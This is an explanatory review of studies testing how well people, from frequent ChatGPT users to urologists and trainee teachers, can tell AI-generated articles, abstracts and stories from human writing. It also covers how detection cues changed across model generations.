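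A majority vote also ignores what only one member knows. If one expert recognises Emily Carter as a scientist who keeps turning up in GPT-4o's articles, and the other four see nothing unusual, the panel votes four to one for a human author. The experts in this study never saw one another's cues, which discussion could spread. *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which groups who worked together were 10 to 15% more accurate than individuals. But a persuasive member with a wrong theory can mislead everyone, and then the votes are no longer independent.

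### Who was tried and who was kept

In the main text, Russell and colleagues say that they recruited four people with backgrounds like that of their best reader, and that all four did well. They explain in an appendix that they chose these four from ten recruits, all with experience of editing LLM-generated text. Each recruit first judged five articles that at most two of the original five readers had got right. Those who got at least four right then judged the rest of the first batch, and the researchers kept anyone who scored at least 54 out of 60. Five of the ten passed the short test, and four of those five passed the long one.

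The researchers therefore tested fifteen people, including the original five, and kept five as experts. They chose the experts for their high scores on the same 60 articles that the first experiment reports, so none of the five could have scored below the 90% cutoff there. One scored exactly 90%, or 54 out of 60.

Luck alone cannot explain the experts' scores. Someone guessing has a 19% chance of passing the short test but practically no chance of getting 54 out of 60. Luck can still inflate the scores, since a reader who is right 85% of the time on average will reach 54 about once in five or six attempts. Only the lucky attempts would have entered the results, so the first experiment probably overestimates the experts' accuracy somewhat.

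The other four experiments are a fairer test because the researchers chose the readers before running them. The panel was right about 239 of their 240 articles. The individual experts' average accuracy fell from 94.7% in the first experiment to 89.7% over the other four, but the researchers had also moved to new models and tried to disguise some of the AI text. The third experiment is better for judging the effect of selection because GPT-4o wrote the AI articles, as in the first. The researchers tried to make these articles harder to detect by having GPT-4o paraphrase them sentence by sentence and use names from the matching human articles, but the experts were still right 95.3% of the time. Selection therefore seems to have inflated the first result very little, unless these changes made the articles easier to spot.

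The panel's clean record on human articles should also be read with caution. With no false alarms in 150 human articles, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at about 2%. Without the first experiment, there are only 120 articles and the limit rises to 2.5%. Medical researchers apply the rule in the same way to side effects that nobody has yet observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. The panel judged only professional American journalism, edited and proofread before publication, so nobody knows how often it would wrongly accuse students or people writing in a second language.

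An institution that hires one such expert instead of five is unlikely to match the panel's results. If AI wrote 5% of the texts, and the expert caught 86.9% of those but also flagged 5.6% of the human-written ones, only about 45% of the expert's accusations would be correct.

### From five experts to frequent users in general

The title of the paper by Russell and colleagues attributes skill at detecting AI-generated text to people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks, and others have repeated the claim in that form. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which is about education, claims that people who regularly use LLMs for writing are significantly better at identifying AI-generated text. It argues that if people can learn the skill, it should become a core competency for teachers and students.

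The evidence for the general claim is thin. Counting the best of the original readers, eleven people had the relevant background, and five of them qualified as experts. None of the four people without it did. If background made no difference and five of the fifteen were just good at the task, all four people without the background would still fail about 15% of the time. The count is crude because it doesn't distinguish a recruit who narrowly missed the threshold from one who guessed, and because recruits also had to pass the short test. Some of those who failed may have been good detectors. Still, most people with the right background did not show the skill. Taking the ten recruits as a sample of such people, the true share who would pass could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

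Russell and colleagues also have little evidence about other kinds of writing. The original five readers judged stories from a Reddit forum alongside AI stories on the same prompts. The results list the future expert with 96.7% hits and 93.3% false alarms, which would mean that this reader called almost every story AI. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation that the non-experts did better on stories than on articles because the Reddit stories were so informal. Perhaps the false alarm figures are really the share of human stories that readers labelled correctly. Until someone settles this, the results are not reliable evidence about fiction.

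*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* tested whether frequent use of LLMs is enough to make people good at detecting machine-generated text, in a larger experiment with 254 Czech speakers. Participants reported how often they used AI, on an eight-point scale from every day to never, then tried to pick the human text from pairs of Czech texts, one written by a person and one by an LLM. Those who received no feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and how often they used AI made no significant difference. Even at the most favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, a daily user's odds of being right would be only about 2.6 times those of someone who never used AI. In Russell and colleagues' study, the experts' odds were about 16 times those of the non-experts.

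The two studies measured different kinds of AI use, so they don't contradict each other. The Czech participants were mostly students and graduates, with an average age of 24, and the researchers asked how often they used AI for any purpose. The five experts used LLMs for writing, three of them only weekly. If their skill did come from experience, it probably came from the hours they spent reading and correcting LLM prose, which a daily chatbot user may never do.

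## What happened when the model changed

Russell and colleagues ran four more experiments, each with 30 new human-written articles and 30 AI articles on the same topics. The same five experts read them all. In the second experiment, the AI articles came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the third, GPT-4o reworded articles it had already written. The fourth used OpenAI's o1-pro, which reasons at length before it answers and came out during the study. In the fifth, o1-pro wrote under instructions to avoid the signs of AI that the experts had listed.

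The table gives each expert's hit rate, with the false alarm rate in brackets, both rounded to whole percentages. Each rate in each experiment is based on 30 articles, so one article changes it by about 3 percentage points.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, reworded | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) | 97 (7) |
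| Reader 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) | 88 (12) |
| Reader 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) | 59 (2) |
| Reader 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (6) |
| Reader 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (1) |
| Average | 93 (3) | 94 (10) | 95 (4) | 79 (3) | 74 (7) | 87 (6) |
| Majority vote | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) | 99 (0) |

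Readers 4 and 5 stayed accurate throughout. Reader 5, a language teacher, caught 28 of the 30 AI articles every time and wrongly flagged two of the 150 human articles. Reader 4, a content writer who had tried ChatGPT and several other models, missed none of the last 90 AI articles. Readers 2 and 3 each had one very bad stretch, on different models.

### Reader 2 and Claude

Reader 2, an editor and proofreader, misjudged one of 60 articles in the GPT-4o batch. In the Claude batch, the same reader missed six AI articles and wrongly flagged nine human ones. The reader's d′, with the usual correction for perfect scores, fell from about 3.8 to 1.3.

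Russell and colleagues attribute the drop to Reader 2's method. This reader relied more than the others on spotting "AI words" and did not know which words Claude overuses. Lack of practice with Claude can't be the whole explanation, because Readers 1, 3 and 4 had not used it either and each caught at least 29 of its 30 articles. Reader 5, the only one who had used Claude, did no better on its articles than on any others.

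The false alarms are harder to explain, because Claude didn't write the human articles. Reader 2 went from no false alarms in 30 articles to nine in 30, which would happen by chance only about one time in 500. Perhaps the new batch of journalism contained more of the words Reader 2 associates with AI. Readers 4 and 5 also flagged slightly more human articles in this batch than in the first. Or perhaps Reader 2 expected to find AI articles, saw few of the familiar words, and started to accept weaker evidence. Russell and colleagues used new human articles in every experiment, so we can't tell these explanations apart from their results.

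Reader 2 did better again on o1-pro, with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, despite never having seen its output. The words this reader had learned to spot in ChatGPT's text seem to have helped more with a newer model from the same company than with a rival's model.

Rewording GPT-4o's articles did not help them avoid detection. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations for the reworded articles, compared with 69.8% for the ordinary ones. The researchers found this increase somewhat counterintuitive. One possible reason is that GPT-4o did the rewording itself, so its word choices shaped every sentence twice. The experts also noticed that quotations in the reworded articles always had the same format and position, for example at the end of each paragraph.

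### Reader 3 and o1-pro

Reader 3, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT daily, classified all 60 articles correctly in the Claude experiment. Two experiments later, this reader caught only five of the 30 articles written by o1-pro, and then none of the 30 disguised ones.

The model o1-pro often wrote contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually", which Reader 3 took as signs of a human author. Reader 3 mentioned formality in none of the explanations for Claude and the reworded GPT-4o articles, in 66.7% of those for o1-pro, and in 83.3% of those for the disguised articles. Treating informality as a sign of a human author misleads the reader once a model learns to write informally, whereas a rule such as "AI overuses *crucial*" only stops working when the model drops the word.

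Reader 3 kept some ability to tell the texts apart. In the undisguised o1-pro experiment, this reader flagged five AI articles and no human ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. The criterion changed most, since Reader 3 now called 55 of 60 articles human. On the disguised articles, d′ was about −0.5, but that figure reflects one wrongly flagged human article and can't be distinguished from zero. The researchers gave no feedback, so Reader 3 could not find out that the rule had failed.

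The other experts also began to look for signs of human writing when they encountered o1-pro's articles, and this helped them. For instance, they pointed out that journalists keep repeating "says", while AI articles vary it with "notes" and "explains". Newspaper writers repeat "says" deliberately, so a chatbot does not reproduce this convention merely by becoming more casual.

For the disguised articles, the researchers refined their instructions until the results could fool the study's first author. The instructions removed some of the clues in the vocabulary, which experts cited in 42.3% of their correct explanations, down from 57.1% for undisguised o1-pro. But other habits remained, such as calling almost everyone "Dr." or "Prof.", which journalists do much less.

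The disguise also led Reader 1 to wrongly flag more human articles, seven of 30 compared with three of the previous 120. This reader still caught 27 of the AI articles, so most of the errors were journalists' articles mistaken for AI.

### What the majority vote conceals

The panel's score barely changed, but its margin for error shrank. If the experts' errors were independent, their individual hit rates imply that the panel would miss about 0.3% of plain GPT-4o articles, 1% of o1-pro articles and 2.7% of disguised ones. A panel that misses 2.7% would still catch all 30 articles in a set about 44% of the time, so the perfect score in the last experiment is weak evidence that the panel was as reliable as at the start.

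Reader 3 called almost everything human, so three of the other four readers had to recognise each disguised article for the panel to catch it. If Reader 2 had failed in the same way, Readers 1, 4 and 5 would all have had to recognise each one, and the panel would have caught only about 84% of the articles.

An institution could not have told from the early results which readers would do badly when the model changed. After two experiments, Readers 3 and 5 had each caught 56 of 60 AI articles and wrongly flagged two of 60 human ones. Reader 5 then missed four of the 60 articles by o1-pro, while Reader 3 missed 55.

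### Words that came and went

Reader 2's list of words would have become less useful anyway. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that "delve" was nearly absent from scientific papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, studied 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction, and found that typical AI words also spiked around 2024 and then faded.

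Kosch and colleagues also describe work by Geng and Trotta, who found that the use of several such words fell sharply in early 2024, after people had identified them as typical of LLMs, while the use of "significant" kept rising. They conclude that word lists soon go out of date.

Published papers can't show why "delve" became less common. Newer models may use it less, or authors may have learned to delete it from drafts. If authors are deleting it, the word would still appear in unedited chatbot text, where readers could use it as a clue.

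*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) offers some evidence that the models themselves changed. The researchers had five models write text and counted the words. EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model from December 2024, used words that have since receded, such as the Korean verbs for "contribute" and "emphasise", about as often as, or more often than, OpenAI's 2024 model. Claude Sonnet 5, from 2026, used those words much less and used newly favoured words at least as often as real abstracts from 2026 do. Across the five models, vocabulary followed the model's year more closely than its maker. The researchers call this consistent with an effect of model generation, not proof of one, and five models are too few to settle the matter. They add that a word list from 2024 would undercount AI use in 2026.

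This seems to conflict with Reader 2's results, which were worse on Claude than on OpenAI's models of the same year. Both could be true if models from the same period share some words they use especially often, and each company's models also have their own.

Wikipedia's editors, who have to find machine-generated text, have seen the same change. Their advice page *Signs of AI writing* collects dated examples. A revision from September 2024 describes the founding of a Catalan statistics institute as "marking a pivotal moment". A draft from July 2026 about the musician Hans Vermeersch is much flatter, but uses "associated with" four times in one passage. Russell and colleagues' experts included "pivotal" in their list of AI words, but not "associated with".

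As of October 2026, the editors' list of the most common signs consists of leftover formatting symbols, AI-written summaries of edits, disclaimers about which sources were available, vague claims of association, and stock phrases about how much media coverage a subject has received. It contains no single words. Several of the signs are specific to writing an encyclopaedia and would not help someone reading a news article.

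The boundaries between eras are also imprecise. *ai writing markers*, a user-made dataset that draws on the Wikipedia page, dates "delve", "tapestry" and "testament" to 2023 through mid-2024. But one of Russell and colleagues' experts was still mocking "testament" in articles by an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Human vocabulary is changing too. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that most AI-associated words had become more common in unscripted spoken English since 2022, while ordinary words showed little net change. "Delve" did not rise significantly, and many of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Whatever the cause, a reader who keeps using an old word list may miss more machine-generated text because newer models use the words less, and may wrongly flag more human text because people use some of them more.

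### Fiction, where readers have had little testing

Russell and colleagues tested readers on stories only in their Reddit pilot. The four non-experts caught 62.5% of the AI stories, compared with 56.7% of the AI articles. The pilot's published false alarm figures may actually be the share of human stories that readers recognised as human. If the figures are right as printed, the non-experts classified only 42% of all the stories correctly. If they are mislabelled, the non-experts were right about 70% of the time and Reader 1 about 95%.

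Even if the higher scores are correct, the test was easier than it would usually be with fiction, because the Reddit writers used "u" for "you", typed in capitals and were often crude, and nobody had asked the LLM to imitate that. The researchers considered many of the differences superficial and switched to articles.

A later and much larger study, *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), examined what distinguishes AI fiction apart from its style. An LLM inferred a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote their own stories from those prompts. The stories averaged about 4,750 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, then answered the same 304 questions about each story, such as how openly it states its theme and how often it jumps in time. People largely agreed with its answers on a sample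 of 240.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the answers, leaving out every question that touched on style. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%. (For human and AI stories separately, F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that are correct with the share of the relevant stories that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.) The classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9% when an LLM rewrote clichés and overblown passages in 278 stories by Gemini.

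The differences are ones that a person could look for:

| Feature of the story | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion mostly appears as bodily sensation | 81% | 38% |
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

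None of these features is enough on its own to tell whether a story is AI-generated. If half the stories were AI-generated, labeling every story with bodily emotion AI-generated and the rest human-written would be right about 71% of the time, but would mislabel 38% of the human-written stories. Adding the narrator's explanations and the lack of subplots would raise accuracy only to about 73%, even if the three features were independent. The classifier did better because it combined hundreds of answers, after training on more than 50,000 stories.

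The study also compares chatbots only with published authors. Its human stories came from anthologies in a collection that dates from 2020, and its AI stories are first attempts at a prompt. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between professional and amateur storytelling, or between edited and unedited work. A student's story could easily have a tidy plot and a stated moral too.

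### Which cues lasted

*What Distinguishes AI-Generated from Human Writing?* (2026), a rapid review of 40 journal studies, sorts the known cues into five groups. Surface cues, such as word choice and grammar, were the most common. Discourse cues concern how a writer organises an argument and signals a point of view, and content cues concern whether claims have any basis in fact or experience. Only software can use the other two, which are how predictable each word is to a language model and the hidden statistical marks that some companies add to their models' output.

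The review concludes that the stability of cues is "conditional rather than universal". Surface cues can work even on short texts, but they change with the genre. Discourse cues work within academic writing but transfer poorly to other kinds of writing. Content cues are especially sensitive to revision. The review considers genre, length and editing, but it does not compare successive generations of models, so it doesn't show which cues still work on newer ones.

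The best available evidence on what happened when the model changed comes from comparing the five experts' results with studies of later text. In one of these studies, Desai and colleagues had frontier models name the lab behind texts by 34 LLMs and explain their answers. Together, the explanations describe each lab's habits.

| Cue | Five experts, 2024 models | Text by later models | How well it lasted |
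|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of AI words | Reader 2 did badly on Claude | "Delve" faded and other words replaced it | Poorly |
| Names | "Emily" or "Sarah" in most GPT-4o and Claude articles, real people in o1-pro's | Gemini still gives invented people stock names | For some models |
| Punctuation | Dashes suggested a human | Em dashes came to suggest AI, then GPT-5.4 cut back on them | Reversed |
| Sentence patterns | "Not only … but also" and lists of three, still visible in o1-pro | GPT's op-eds balance opposites, Claude's favour short, punchy sentences | In part |
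| Quotations | Reader 5, who focused on them, caught 93.3% from every model | Claude's speakers sound polished, Gemini invents sources, GPT avoids inventing details | Well, for some models |
| Originality | Reader 4, who asked what an article was for, missed none by o1-pro | Human stories make rarer narrative choices | Well |
| Over-explaining | Experts often complained of it | AI narrators explain their themes more often | Well, but weak alone |

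The experts took dashes as a sign of human writing, but within months many people believed the opposite. In *Too many em dashes?* (Interaksyon, 2025), psychologist Roger Kreuz describes a study in which many participants named heavy use of em dashes as a sign of AI, though they detected AI text only slightly better than chance. Kreuz suggests that people associate the dash with experienced writers and suspect anything that seems too good. According to *StoryScope*, AI text does overuse the dash, but GPT-5.4 uses it much less than earlier models, so neither rule would have stayed reliable.

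Cues about what a text says and why lasted better than the cues about wording at the top of the table. A plausible reason is that a company can train a model out of a favourite word or punctuation mark without otherwise changing what it writes. To give an article a clear purpose, however, the model has to plan it differently. In the study of fiction, the researchers make the same argument about plots, which an editor can't change without substantial rewriting.

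The evidence from the experts is thin, though. Only one reader relied mainly on quotations, and only one on an article's purpose. Readers 4 and 5 may have been better readers, or may have used cues they didn't mention. Nobody has taught a group of readers to use only one kind of cue and then tested them on a new model.

The quotation cue also has a weakness, since it worked partly because the models had no interviews to draw on. Desai and colleagues' detectors describe GPT's news articles as pointing out gaps in the evidence and staying generic where other models would supply details. Such an article may have no suspicious quotations, so a reader would have to notice the missing details instead.

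### Growing sameness

If models are becoming more alike, a reader who learns to recognize one model's writing should find the next model's easier to recognize. Desai and colleagues cite several 2026 studies reporting that AI writing is becoming more uniform. In one of them, Clark and colleagues found that leading models from different companies share a dense style that people find harder to read.

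In *StoryScope*, too, the average distance between human and AI stories across all the narrative features was 1.6 times the average distance between different models' stories. When the classifier had to identify the source of each story, its six most common confusions were all between AI models, most often Gemini and DeepSeek. *StoryScope* also ranked the six stories for each prompt by how unusual their narrative choices were. The human story was the most unusual 57.8% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance.

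However, the models remain distinguishable. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 20% of those from eight other labs. It attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. They link this to reports that some labs train their models on the output of other labs' models. If they are right, familiarity with Claude's prose should also help people detect Kimi's.

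Identifying the exact model was much harder. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for about half of the texts by models from before mid-2025 and for none of the texts by 24 models from 2026. Desai and colleagues relate this difference to how long each model had been public. Human readers face a similar problem, since learning how a new model writes takes time, and the model may be replaced before most readers have learned it.

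Kosch and colleagues found no such convergence in papers by human researchers, many of whom now use LLMs. Vocabulary at CHI became more varied, and sentence rhythm did not become more uniform. Phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021 but had returned to their historical level by 2026. These results are compatible with the studies of AI text, because people choose, edit and mix what a chatbot gives them. They suggest that human prose, at least in this field, is not drifting towards a single style, so readers may still be able to contrast it with AI writing.

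### Signals in the text and readers who can use them

The studies of 2026 models show that AI text still differs from human text. When Desai and colleagues prompted Gemini 4 Carbon to act as a detector, it caught 97% of fully AI-generated documents, and the fiction classifier worked without stylistic evidence. But both detectors were software, which can combine many weak signals consistently, while a person reading a 700-word article may notice only a few.

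Desai and colleagues' detectors explain their verdicts in terms people can follow, such as hedged claims, stated morals and precise technical detail. This makes it likely that some readers could use the same signals, but doesn't show that they can. The non-experts in the five-reader study read the same articles as the experts and still guessed.

Nobody appears to have repeated the five-reader experiments on models from late 2025 or 2026, so the newest model they cover is still o1-pro, from December 2024. Reader 5 performed the same on three models, while Reader 3 went from a perfect score to almost no correct detections in two experiments. Five readers are too few to show which outcome is more typical of skilled readers, or how many skilled readers would still be accurate today.

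## Researchers, doctors, teachers and linguists as detectors

Schools, journals and hospitals usually rely on teachers, editors and doctors to detect machine-generated text. These professionals may know their subject well but have little experience with chatbots. In experiments, such professionals have scored from below chance to almost perfect. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) reported in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* that 19 language technology researchers were right 87.6% of the time across nine languages. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) reported in *Confidence without consensus?* that eight urologists correctly identified 49.3% of AI-generated abstracts in their own field and 62.4% of human ones. The two groups took very different tests, so the gap doesn't by itself show that language researchers are better detectors than doctors.

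### Nineteen language researchers

To find the upper limit of human skill, Wang and colleagues left out lay readers. They tested six final-year undergraduates who had done a year or two of research on detecting machine-generated text, three master's students, six doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers. All knew LLM output well, and almost all judged texts in their native language.

The human texts came from 16 collections, including news, school essays, tweets and encyclopaedia entries. LLMs from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the machine-generated texts, often from little more than a title. The researchers later repeated 13 of the tests with revised prompts that told the models to avoid the features that had revealed their earlier texts as machine-generated.

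The table gives accuracy in most of these tests as whole percentages. "Pairs" means forced choice between a human text and an AI text.

| Texts | Test | First prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic news, *Youm7* | Pairs | 93 | 52 |
| Arabic news, SANAD collection | Pairs | 100 | 66 |
| Arabic article summaries | Pairs | 82 | 63 |
| Arabic tweets | Single texts | 50 | not repeated |
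| Chinese answers on the website Zhihu | Pairs | 100 | 94 |
| Chinese school essays | Two texts, with any mix of origins | 97 | not repeated |
| Chinese government reports | One human text among three | 97 | not repeated |
| English summaries of peer reviews | Pairs | 100 | not repeated |
| Hindi news | Pairs | 85 | 66 |
| Italian news, GPT-4o | Pairs | 100 | 85 |
| Japanese news | Pairs | 86 or 62 | 86 |
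| Kazakh Wikipedia | Pairs | 80 | not repeated |
| Russian news | Pairs | 100 | 87 |
| Russian academic summaries | Single texts | 80 | 69 |
| Vietnamese news summaries | Pairs | 80 | 63 |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | Pairs | 51 | 47 |

The main figure of 87.6% is a simple average of 21 results, 17 of which come from forced-choice tests. Readers averaged about 90% on those 17, which corresponds to about 82% on single texts for a reader who favours neither answer.

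Only two tests used single texts. In one, a reader judged 900 Arabic tweets and was right 50.1% of the time, catching 43% of the AI tweets and wrongly flagging 36% of the human ones (a d′ of about 0.2). In the other, a reader judged 300 Russian summaries and was right 80% of the time. Two thirds of the tweets were AI-generated, and probably about two thirds of the summaries, so always answering "machine" would have scored about 67% on either test. The 80% is modestly better than that, and the 69% that the same reader scored after the prompts changed is barely better.

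The Japanese result is doubtful. Wang and colleagues list 86.4% in their table of results but 62% in their description of the test. The 21 results average 87.6% only with the lower figure. With the higher one, the average would be 88.8%.

Wikipedia entries, tweets and summaries were the hardest kinds of text. Wang and colleagues suggest that LLMs imitate Wikipedia well because it is common in their training data. The reader of the Vietnamese entries noticed only small slips of tone, such as a sentence that praised the city of Hai Phong as an attractive destination for investors. Scores were lowest for Vietnamese, Kazakh, Hindi and Japanese, but most tests had only one or two readers, so a low score could reflect a hard language, a hard genre or a weak reader.

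### What gave the machines away

The readers reported five differences that recurred across languages. Human texts were more concrete, with exact dates, sums, names and sources. They contained cultural and religious nuance that the AI texts lacked, such as the Urdu words and idioms in Hindi journalism. They also varied more in length, structure and mood, whereas AI-generated school essays were neutral or cheerful and followed a fixed order from "first" to "finally". The AI texts contained more formatting and sometimes switched to another language.

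Formatting probably accounts for much of the high accuracy. In the *Youm7* test, the human articles were single blocks of text, while GPT-4o divided its articles into short sections, and the reader relied on this difference. The Italian models put headlines between double asterisks, the code that chatbots use for bold type, and the reader scored close to 100% after seeing two or three examples. AI-generated summaries of peer reviews often contained a line such as "Decision: Accepted", which people rarely wrote.

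Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the human texts may have lost their formatting during collection and conversion. If so, the readers were partly detecting how a file had been processed, and a student who pastes an essay into a plain document would remove the same clue. The researchers stripped line breaks and other obvious signs from both the human and machine-generated Japanese news, which would fit the lower of the two scores reported for that test.

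### Eight urologists and four versions of each study

Hack and colleagues chose 15 urology papers from 2025 and 2026, removed the titles, names and journals, and pasted the main text into the ordinary chat versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models therefore didn't have to invent findings, as an LLM given only a title does. Each model received the same instructions to write a four-part abstract of 230 to 250 words, using only figures from the paper.

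Including the published abstracts, there were 60 texts, four for each study. The researchers gave all of them the same headings and spread out the four versions of each study. Eight urologists, seven of them still in specialist training, labelled each abstract human, AI or unsure.

Because all four versions reported the same study, the urologists could not use the topic or the plausibility of the findings as a clue. The versions still differed in more than style, because each model selected and arranged the results independently.

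| Author of the abstract | Share labelled AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 37.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 0.49 |
| All three models | 49.3% | 0.30 |

The urologists barely distinguished Claude's abstracts from human ones. They answered "human" for 54% of the abstracts, so they were right more often about human abstracts than about AI ones. Only a quarter of the abstracts were human, so overall they were right 53% of the time. Answering "AI" every time would have been right 75% of the time.

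Each study appeared four times, so the urologists could have worked out that at most one version was the original, but on average they labelled about two of the four as human-written.

The urologists commented that they suspected AI when an abstract was generic or lacked clinical detail. That rule had worked for the language researchers, whose models often had only a title to work from, but it works badly when a model has the whole paper. GPT-5.5's abstracts contained 66 numbers on average, compared with 30 in the human ones, 36 in Claude's and 35 in Gemini's. GPT-5.5 was the easiest model to recognise, and the urologists rated its abstracts lower for quality than the human ones. Hack and colleagues suggest that so many numbers may have seemed mechanical, in which case the clue was too much detail rather than a lack of it.

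These results are fragile because there were only eight readers. One urologist gave nine of the 14 "unsure" answers, and excluding that person made the differences between human abstracts and those by GPT-5.5 and Gemini statistically significant. Some of the published abstracts may also have been written with undisclosed help from an LLM, which would make the urologists look less accurate than they were. Neither the readers' confidence nor their agreement with one another predicted correct answers.

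Hack also led a very similar study of ear, nose and throat abstracts, in which 20 clinicians were right 44.7% of the time. They made the opposite error, more often mistaking human abstracts for AI.

### Results from other professions

Several often-cited results are dated because they come from ChatGPT's first year or so. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) gave the December 2022 version of ChatGPT the titles of 50 papers from leading medical journals and asked it to write abstracts. Four members of their team, all used to reading abstracts, identified 34 of the 50 generated abstracts and wrongly flagged seven of the 50 real ones.

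Casal and Kessler (2023), in *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, tested 72 editorial board members of leading applied linguistics journals. Each judged four abstracts on a seven-point scale from "definitely AI" to "definitely human", with "not sure" in the middle. The overall identification rate was 38.9%. This may not be as bad as it looks, because if "not sure" counted as a failure, picking one of the seven answers at random would have succeeded only 43% of the time.

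Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, asked 89 trainee teachers in Germany to judge four essays, two by secondary-school pupils writing in English as a foreign language and two by ChatGPT. The trainees recognised 45.1% of the AI essays and 53.7% of the pupils' essays, no better than guessing. In a second experiment, 200 experienced teachers could not reliably identify the AI texts either, though there were some signs that they judged more accurately than the trainees. Because the first experiment used only four essays, one unusual essay could have changed the result.

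Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, also tested an early ChatGPT, version 3.5, in the summer of 2023. They gave 22 medical experts and 13 humanities scholars a week to judge two pairs of German term papers, with one paper in each pair written by a medical student and the other by ChatGPT. The readers identified the ChatGPT paper in 48 of 69 decisions (70%).

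*Is it Cake or is it AI?* includes 63 lecturers from a study by Fiedler and Döpke (2025). The lecturers judged excerpts in the style of German theses and did only slightly better than chance.

Two retina specialists in a Brazilian study did much better, with an overall accuracy of 83.1%. Bulla, Scocco and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, took 20 questions that viewers had posted on a YouTube channel. Four other doctors and four chatbots answered each one in Portuguese in the spring of 2024. The two judges recognised 154 of 160 human answers and 112 of 160 chatbot answers (each answer counts twice, once per judge).

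The next table puts these studies on one scale, with the five frequent LLM users from Russell and colleagues' experiments for comparison. The d′ values are rough because they pool readers who may have differed greatly.

| Readers | Texts | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five frequent LLM users | News and magazine articles | 87% | 6% | 2.7 |
| Bulla and colleagues: two retina specialists | Answers to patients | 70% | 4% | 2.3 |
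| Gao and colleagues: four biomedical researchers | Medical abstracts | 68% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Doru and colleagues: 35 academics and doctors | Term papers, in pairs | 70% of pairs right | – | 0.7 |
| Fiedler and Döpke: 63 lecturers | Thesis excerpts | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Hack and colleagues: eight urologists | Urology abstracts | 49% | 38% | 0.3 |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues: 89 trainee teachers | School essays | 45% | 46% | 0.0 |

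Being a doctor or an academic predicts little about detection skill, since doctors rank both near the top and near the bottom. Differences in answer length may also explain the retina specialists' ranking.

### Knowledge of the subject

Doru and colleagues tested whether knowing the subject helps with detection. Each medical reader received one pair of papers close to their own specialty and one further from it, while the humanities scholars were experts in texts but not in medicine. The medical experts were right in 72% of decisions and the humanities scholars in 65%. Across both groups, readers were right 68% of the time on the more familiar topic and 72% on the less familiar one. With only 69 decisions, these differences could easily be due to chance, but a large effect can't be ruled out either. The odds of being right on an unfamiliar topic could be anywhere from about a third to almost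 three times the odds on a familiar one.

Of the 187 reasons the readers gave, only three concerned errors of content, and all three came from medical experts. Readers mostly pointed to wording, layout, repetition and incoherence, which people can notice without medical training. Doru and colleagues cite a similar result by Waltzer and colleagues, in which 140 college instructors also identified the ChatGPT essay in 70% of pairs, and those who knew the topic did no better.

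Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, chose readers with specialist knowledge, expecting it to help them notice mistakes. Five researchers in healthcare simulation, which trains medical staff with staged scenarios, judged 150 introductions to articles in that field. The introductions took five forms, ranging from entirely human-written, through light and heavy editing by GPT-4o, to entirely AI-generated. The readers identified the correct form 19% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

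That task is much harder than telling human from AI, but the readers also did badly on introductions written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. They judged 18 of the 30 human introductions to be either all human or all AI, and 13 of those verdicts were "all AI". They gave 13 such verdicts on fully AI-generated introductions, and ten of them were "all human". The numbers are small, but these specialists, like some of the lay readers, seem to have noticed a difference between the two kinds of text and mistaken which was which.

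Specialist knowledge helps detect machine-generated text only when the model makes mistakes, and the models made few obvious ones. Even when ChatGPT had to invent results for Gao and colleagues, its patient numbers were plausible. It gave studies of hypertension many more patients than studies of rare diseases, and its totals were close to the real ones (a correlation of 0.76 on a logarithmic scale). Specialists have even fewer mistakes to catch when the model is given the actual paper.

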